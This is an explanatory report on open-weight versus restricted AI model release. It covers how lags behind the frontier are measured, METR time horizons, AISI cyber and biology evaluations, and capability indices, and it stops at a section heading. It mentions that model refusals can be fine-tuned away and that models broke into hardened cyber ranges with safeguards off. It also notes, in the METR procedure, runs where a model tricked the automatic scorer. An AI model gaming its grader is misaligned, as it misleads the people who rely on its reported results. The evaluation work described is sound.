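# Trends in frontier AI capabilities and the choice between open and restricted model release

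## What open and restricted release mean, and what a lag measures

A company that has trained a large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, has to decide who may use it and on what terms. Some companies put the model on the internet for anyone to download. Others keep it on their own servers and let people use it through an app or a paid programming interface. Governments, research institutes and independent analysts now measure how fast the best models improve and how many months downloadable models take to match them. Both supporters and opponents of open release cite these numbers, so it is useful to know exactly what they measure.

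### What weights are

Training an AI model produces a list of numbers, called its weights. The model computes every answer from the user's input and those numbers, so whoever has the list has, in practice, the model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, or parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the successor's file at about 5.6 terabytes with two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes with half a byte, and adds that a machine with consumer graphics cards has basically no chance of running it. Anyone can download these models, but most people can't run them at home. A university, a mid-sized company or a criminal group with some money can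 rent the necessary hardware.

Weights alone are not enough to run a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if its developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A researcher who has all of these can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next unit of text. A user of a closed model sees only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. The hidden procedure in between may involve several models, plus filters before and after them, so an outsider who tests a closed model is testing the whole system.

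Someone who holds the weights can run the model without sending private data to anyone, study its internals and share copies. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, for instance in a minority language that the developer neglected. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that weights matter more for governance than training data or code because they let users modify the model so extensively.

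Companies often call such a release "open source", usually wrongly. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, reserves that term for models that also come with their training data and code, so that others can replicate the work. OLMo and Pythia meet this definition, while Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are open-weight. The distinction matters a great deal to scientists who want to know why a model behaves as it does, but much less to arguments about capability and risk, which are about who can run and alter a model.

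### The range of release

A developer can keep a model entirely in-house, release everything needed to rebuild it from scratch, or choose one of several options in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to write, uses a similar scale with newer examples. The table below draws on both.

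| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Example | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo | Anything |
| Vetted access | A few chosen users can send requests | Anthropic's Mythos | Choose the users, watch them, cut them off |
| Hosted app | Anyone with an account can use the app | Midjourney v7 | Monitor use, change filters, ban accounts, shut the model down |
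| API | Build software on the model, sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's servers | Claude 4, GPT-5 | The same, and limit the rate of requests |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Publish a newer version, enforce a licence |
| Open source | All that, and retrain from the published data and code | OLMo, Pythia | Publish a newer version |

Solaiman's scale has no separate level for vetted access, because she treats gating as a choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or even downloads. She does treat staged release as a level, although it is really a way of moving toward more open release. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the possible harms between releases. "Restricted release" covers every release in the table in which the weights stay private, from vetted access to the API.

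Each step down the table makes outside research and auditing easier and control harder. Control also has a drawback, according to Solaiman, because it gives power to the company that decides who gets access. The steps are far from equal in size. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws a red break across the spectrum at the point where weights become public. A developer who discovers a problem after that point cannot update the safety filters, revoke access, look at usage patterns or switch the system off, all of which are possible while the weights are private.

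### Why nobody can take weights back

If a developer discovers a dangerous capability after publishing a model's weights, the developer or the hosting site can delete the file. Deletion deters casual users, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere, and a motivated person needs only one of those. The developer can also release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

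Attempts to limit or delay the release of weights have a poor record. Stability AI launched its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but Solaiman reports that they leaked 12 days after the launch. Meta had a similar problem with LLaMA in 2023. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the company at first fought to take down weights that had begun to spread, then released Llama 2 for open download that July. Solaiman concludes that gating a downloadable model is an unreliable technical mechanism but still something of a barrier.

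A developer that releases a model's weights still keeps a legal claim. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model's licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it under two conditions. A company that sells the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year has to sign a separate agreement, and very large products have to display the model's name. A firm with a reputation and money to lose has reason to respect these commercial terms, but they won't stop someone who already intends to break the law. Lambert observes that many such licences have never come before a court.

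### Safeguards in the model and safeguards around it

Developers protect models against misuse in two places, and publishing the weights affects the two very differently.

Model-level safeguards are built into the weights. Usually, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A developer can also leave material out of the training data so that the model never learns it well. For example, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported at the launch that Moonshot had cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. By the company's figures in Metro Libre, the published model solves 81% of the problems on one of Moonshot's own security benchmarks, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, a real but fairly modest reduction.

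System-level safeguards are protections that a host adds around a model, typically classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and account bans. Downloading a model's weights does not provide these safeguards. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can build its own filters, but a person who runs a private copy can choose to have none.

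So open weights come with only model-level safeguards, and these are under the control of the people they are meant to restrain. A user can fine-tune the refusals away, as Bengio and colleagues note, and nobody is in a position to notice. Researchers have run many tests of how much effort this takes and whether restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals.

### Lag and score gap

The frontier is the best capability that any model has reached on a stated test by a stated date. The choice of test matters because a model can lead on one and trail on another. When analysts say that open-weight models are "four months behind the frontier", they are comparing the record for open-weight models on such a test with the record for closed models.

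Take an open-weight model that scores *S* and whose weights appear on date *D*. Then

lag = *D* − (the first date on which a closed model scored *S* or more).

The score gap compares the two records on a single date *t*:

score gap = (best closed score by *t*) − (best open-weight score by *t*).

The two measures need not rise and fall together, and a chart with invented numbers shows why. Time runs left to right over 16 months. Each record stays flat until a better model comes out, then jumps, so each line looks like a staircase. The closed record is the line of equals signs, the open-weight record is the line of o's, and the vertical axis is not to scale.

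```
 130 |                           =====================
 129 |                                             ooo
 105 |                  =========
 104 |                              ooooooooooooooo
 100 |==================
  98 |               ooooooooooooooo
      J  F  M  A  M  J  J  A  S  O  N  D  J  F  M  A
```

At the start of June, an open-weight model comes out with a score of 98. Closed models passed that level in January, so the lag is five months, and the score gap is only 2 points. In November, the next open-weight model scores 104. Closed models reached that level in July, so the lag has shortened to four months. But a closed model scored 130 in October, so the score gap is now 26 points. The following April, an open-weight model scores 129. The lag has grown to six months, while the score gap has shrunk to 1 point.

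In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, described the time gap as the horizontal distance between the two lines and the score gap as the vertical distance. A big closed release widens the score gap on the day it comes out but doesn't change any lag already measured. During a long period without major frontier releases, the score gap shrinks as open-weight developers catch up, while the time gap grows because the frontier score they are trying to match gets older. The claim that "the gap is closing" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which gap.

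### Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days or 93?

On 3 December 2026 Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made this comparison with real models. He took his scores from the Progress Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, a capability index that boils many tests down to one number per model. (The method is item response theory, as Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* states; examiners use the same statistics to compare pupils who sat different questions.)

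Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Raschka measures the lag to the later date. That is the right choice, since for this purpose K3.1 Pro was a closed model during those 12 days, and Moonshot could have withdrawn it. The model scores 337. Raschka found that the first publicly available closed model with at least that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, so the lag at release is 64 days.

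By 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on the index, and Fable 5.1 was 93 days old. Raschka gives this figure as well. Neither model had changed in the intervening 29 days. The two numbers simply answer different questions:

- How long after a closed model did an open-weight model reach the same level? 64 days. This number is fixed for good.
- How old is the level that open-weight models have reached today? 93 days. This number goes up by one every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops.

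The invented chart has the same sawtooth in it. The model that came out in June with a lag of five months was, by the end of October, offering a level ten months old; the next day's release cut that to four. Averaged over every day from June to the end of March, the age of the open level comes to about seven months, while the three lags at release average five. Nobody has made a mistake in either calculation. But a person who sets K3.1 Pro's 93 days beside the 130 days that Raschka gives for DeepSeek-R1 at its launch has mixed the two up, and the proper partner for 130 is 64. (His other lags at release run from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B through 95 for Kimi K3 to 175 for Amazon's Ergo.)

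Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, and its score of 323 matched a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. But K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, had already been free to download for almost four weeks, so Ergo did not set a new open-weight record. The 175-day lag applies to American open-weight models, since Ergo led that group, but not to open-weight models as a whole. It matters to a hospital that will only run an American model, but is irrelevant to someone worried about what a malicious user could get hold of that week.

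Analysts also differ over the date from which to measure the lag. For each day in the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. Epoch thus measures from when the closed frontier surpassed a given level, while Raschka measures from when a closed model first reached it, which can be much earlier. On the invented chart, if a one-point difference is noise, the open-weight model of November is one month behind by Epoch's rule and four by Raschka's.

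The lag can also be quite different from one kind of task to another. K3.1 Pro "matches" Fable 5.1 on a general index, but the benchmark results in IT之家 put it well ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test (65.7 to 57.9), and behind on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test (74.7 to 83.0), as one would expect of a model whose makers had cut its hacking data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a mid-October finding, from before the K3.1 Pro release, that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, scored the same as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

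However a lag is measured, it has two limitations. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A lag also cannot be measured until an open-weight model catches up. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. No open-weight model had matched it, so the lag for that score was still unknown. Someone who has to prepare for the day when anybody can download a model as strong as Fable 5.2 can use the figures of 64 and 93 to help guess when that will be, but only if future lags resemble past ones.

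A developer with a finished model, or an official with power over its release, has to judge what publishing its weights would add to what people can already download or use through an interface, knowing that publication cannot be reversed. This is a narrower question than how far open models lag behind restricted ones. What can they learn about the effect of publishing from a lag measured in days or points?

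## Task suites and time horizons: how fast the frontier moves

The difference in ability that a four-month lag represents depends on how much the best models improve in four months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that dates from 2023, and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, have both published direct measurements of how fast the best models improve. They give models large sets of tasks, known as task suites, and count how often the models succeed.

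### Tasks graded by human expertise

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute ran most tasks ten times per model. The report's charts plot the best result any model had reached by each date.

AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to do them, because outsiders can learn little from a success rate on a secret test. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task usually requires more than ten. The best models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which is a low bar. Models still mostly failed at long attacks. On a cyber range with nine stages, they increasingly completed the easiest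 of the three stages for which AISI published results, but seldom completed the other two, even when they could attempt each stage separately.

AISI's biology and chemistry questions are open-ended and deliberately hard. People with PhDs or similar experience score 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than the biologists. They overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% higher, or roughly 61% of the available marks. "Beyond PhD level" here therefore means scoring higher than specialists on a test where the specialists get less than half the marks.

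Some of AISI's other biology tests come closer to laboratory work. Models first wrote workable experimental protocols in late 2024, and the institute had some of these tested in a laboratory. In a separate study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. The models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

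On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. Experts estimated these task lengths rather than timing people doing the tasks.

All of these are AISI's own measurements. The *Trends Report* also repeats two outside findings that a reader could easily mistake for the government's own. METR found that models can handle increasingly long tasks in many fields, and the figure of a four-to-eight-month gap between open and closed models comes from external data.

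The scores also depend on how much work testers put into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model and raised that model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text budget that an unoptimised one needed. AISI therefore warns that it may underestimate what models can do at their best.

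### How to measure a time horizon

Percentages run out at 100, and 50% on one suite can't be compared with 50% on another. METR uses human working time as its unit instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker that the organisation updates as it tests new models, describes the procedure:

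1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the model. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the automatic scorer and rescore them.
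3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 in a smooth S shape, to the model's success rate. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains, so each doubling of length takes up the same space.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon the length at which it crosses 80%.

In symbols, the probability *p* of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

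*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*b*)

where *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *H* the fraction is one half. For 80% success, (*t* / *H*)^*b* has to equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is *H* divided by 4^(1/*b*). Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of four hours and *b* = 1: its 80% horizon is only one hour. People who quote "the" time horizon of a model without the success rate can easily be four times apart.

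A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. When the model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. The 50% chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's first suite, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is more like a new hire or a freelancer than somebody who knows the project, and METR thinks its timings probably overstate how long an expert with the right background would need.

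### METR's series

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table shows the results for five of them.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite | Confidence interval, new suite |
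|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 55% between the two columns mostly because METR changed the tasks, not because the model improved. The new suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones, which also made progress look about 20% faster.

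The start date affects the doubling time even more. Measured from 2019, the doubling time is 196 days, though this fit still uses old-suite values for the earliest models. Measured from 2023 it is 131 days, and from 2024 it is 89. The 89-day figure is the most striking but also the least certain, because it covers the shortest period. METR gives confidence intervals for the other two figures on at least one of the suites, but none for this one.

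On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the curve-fitting that discourages extreme shapes. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January values above predate the fix, so those at the bottom of the table are probably somewhat too high.

By then the suite had a more serious problem, which was imprecision at long horizons. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had guessed in January that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her forecasts much too conservative, but she also declined to take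 the 12-hour estimate literally.

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, there is almost no data on the falling side of the curve, so METR has to extrapolate the 50% point and the uncertainty range is wide. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein urging people to take the organisation's warnings about noise literally. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

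### Cyber tasks: eight months, then 4.7

AISI applied METR's method to its own cyber tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon doubled every eight months, a figure the *Trends Report* describes as an upper bound. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports both figures and shows that the second stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

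Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trend lines. AISI does not claim to know whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it can't tell from its suite, which has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text a model may process. AISI deliberately sets that limit fairly low, at 2.5 million tokens per task, to hold scores down, because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

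For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data over the same period, also at 80% success, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The two suites have different tasks but show nearly the same speed. They aren't fully independent, because both test models from largely the same few companies and both use human working time as the scale.

AISI has relied more on cyber ranges because the task suites are nearly exhausted. In the spring of 2026 it had two, both simulating small networks with no active defence. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on the first, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts. It completed the second, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

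AISI then built a harder test, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company with proper security controls. Its designers planted no route through them. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

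The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, one important Windows protection was disabled, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The models also only had to recover one administrator's password hash. But they had no human help, and AISI regards the result as the minimum they can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the range, and that models beat it the first time the institute used it. This is about what one should expect at a doubling time of 4.7 months, because the best models' time horizon roughly doubles while such a test is being prepared.

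### How much the human times matter

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls METR's sample of human testers exceedingly small and biased. METR expresses time horizons in terms of how long tasks take humans, so if the human times are wrong, the horizons are too.

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those lengths through the whole calculation and also counted failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

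If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, so the line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down without changing its slope. The slope can change only if the factor grows or shrinks with task length, which might happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for that and asked METR to supply some. ErnestScribbler posted the analysis on a forum on 29 November 2026, and AI wrote almost all of the code, so it deserves some caution, but the argument about slopes doesn't depend on the code.

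A second statistical problem is that each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lee gives time horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, so nearly all of the growth between these two models was in the easier range. Growth since then has been above that range, which makes the recent doublings look more impressive than the earlier ones.

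Other evidence points to a real acceleration. After an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models had improved on a capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The finding covers only one company, though, and rests partly on models that the public can't use.

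### Test tasks and ordinary work

Witkin's other complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. METR concedes much of this. Its research found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer by its screen, using rougher data. Growth was similarly exponential, but horizons differed greatly between fields.

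METR's newest work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), tries to fill some of the gaps in the old suite by adding open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

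Data from inside the companies show how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, covers research tasks that its staff hand to AI agents. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, even though for the previous half year METR's tasks had been too short to measure the best models. The agents' success rate varied widely by type of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

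Naam makes the same comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for vague or impossible requests. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. They are extrapolated from a capability index, not measured by METR, so the exact multiples should be treated with caution, but the difference is still large.

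It is harder to tell whether progress on real work is also slower. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam looks at the length of task they could complete with 80% success and finds that it grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

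### What a lag is worth in task length

With a doubling time, one can convert a lag into a difference in horizon. Suppose the frontier horizon doubles every *d* months and a follower stays *L* months behind. The follower has the horizon that the leader had *L* months ago, and since then the leader has gone through *L*/*d* doublings. So

leader's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(*L*/*d*).

If the time horizon doubles every four months, a follower four months behind has half the leader's horizon. If it doubles every seven months, the leader's horizon is 2^(4/7), or about 1.5, times the follower's. The table also includes AISI's two cyber estimates and the upper end of the four-to-eight-month range in the *Trends Report*.

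| Doubling time | Factor at a lag of 4 months | Factor at a lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The factor stays the same as long as *L* and *d* do, but the absolute difference keeps growing. If the leader can handle four-hour tasks and the follower two-hour tasks, and the lag and doubling time are both four months, then a year later the leader can handle 32-hour tasks and the follower 16-hour tasks. The factor is still two, but the difference has grown from two hours to 16.

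The frontier moves in jumps, so the formula gives an average. The factor is larger just after a release like Mythos Preview and shrinks before the next one. According to Fithian's analysis, a factor of two also means less among very short tasks than among long ones.

Converting the lag from months into a ratio of task lengths matters most when someone reports that the lag has shortened. AISI puts open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If the doubling time was eight months then and is 4.7 now, the ratio rose from 1.7–2.4 to 1.8–2.8, so the gap shrank in months but grew slightly in task length. But AISI's 4.7-month estimate goes back to late 2024. If the doubling time was 4.7 months throughout, the ratio for 2025 was 2.4–4.4, and the gap has narrowed on both measures.

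## Composite indices and the lag they show

Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones requires a test that hundreds of models have taken and that stays useful for years. No single benchmark meets both requirements. Epoch AI notes that most saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and scores stop rising. The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. In a comparison last updated in February 2025, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 led Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on a set of hard science questions and by 29 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Neither these gaps nor their average can be converted into a lag in months.

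### From many tests to one scale

Capability indices get around this with item response theory, the method that examiners use. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, with both on the same scale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, uses a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

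*p* / (1 − *p*) = 10^((*A* − *D*) / 400)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *A* the model's ability and *D* the task's difficulty. When *A* equals *D*, the odds are 1 to 1, so the model solves the task half the time. If *A* is 400 points above *D*, the odds are 10 to 1, which is ten successes in eleven tries, or 91%. Another 400 points raises the odds to 100 to 1 but the success rate only to 99%. So a lead of a few percentage points near the top of a test can represent a large difference in ability.

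Nobody knows the models' abilities or the tests' difficulties beforehand, so a program searches for the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores at once. This works because the tests have some models in common. In an invented example with three models, the old one scores 50% on an easy test and the middle one scores 90%. On a hard test, the middle one scores 10% and the new one scores 50%. The old and new models have never taken the same test, but each step up multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine, which is about 380 points on CAISI's scale. The new model is therefore about 760 points above the old one.

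The whole comparison depends on the middle model. If its developers had trained it specifically for the easy test, its score there would overstate its ability, and the estimated gap between the other two models would be too large. Real indices have many such links, so one odd result distorts them less.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's version is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* states that the index belongs to Epoch alone.

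The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item. By the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point, and it varies a lot. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks of equal difficulty, one made of unusual machine-learning tasks and the other of visual puzzles:

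| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI scores sharply separate models of similar strength, except when both are far above or both far below the benchmark's level. WeirdML scores separate models less sharply but over a wider range. The fitting procedure estimates these differences from the data, so nobody at Epoch assigns weights by hand.

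People still choose the benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and it added older tests to cover weaker models. Epoch excludes rankings based on head-to-head votes because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The results come from Epoch's own runs, independent leaderboards and developers, who may publish only their favorable scores. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

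The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. The effect of an 8-point gap on benchmark scores depends on the benchmark. If a closed model scores 50%, the formula predicts that a model 8 points lower on the index will score 35% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope but only 16% on one with ARC-AGI's. Epoch AI also offers a rougher conversion, in which 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

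Epoch AI refits all scores together whenever new results arrive, so an old model's score can change even though the model hasn't. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, a gap of almost 8 points. In a later edition that includes models up to August, they score 161.7 and 151.0, a gap of almost 11. The increase of about three points is equivalent to more than two months of progress at the frontier, so scores from different editions shouldn't be combined in one calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, mainly to improve estimates of uncertainty. All of Epoch's general lag estimates predate that change.

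### The two Artificial Analysis indices

Artificial Analysis publishes two general indices that people often confuse. The better-known one, the Intelligence Index, combines tests that the company selects and replaces as they become too easy. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0 as an average of ten benchmarks, with harder business tasks replacing saturated knowledge tests. Version 5.0.1 has nine, covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. One of the nine would not fit into the ECI because it scores models by comparing them with each other. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that a panel of judges compares pairs of models' work on 220 office tasks, and the results are converted into chess-style ratings, with one DeepSeek model fixed at 1600.

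An index like this is useful for choosing between current models but not for tracking progress over time, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51 points. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released the following June, scored 51 on version 4.1. Putting both scores on one chart would suggest that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.2, but on version 4.1 it matched GPT-5.4, which came out three months after GPT-5.2.

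Artificial Analysis describes its Progress Index as a single scale that stays consistent over time, so that people can compare models released years apart. The index draws on the company's own evaluations and takes each model at the effort setting where it scores highest. Raschka used it for his December figures because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. The Progress Index and ECI use different scales, so the 31-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can't be compared with Epoch's 8-point gap.

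### How fast the frontier rises

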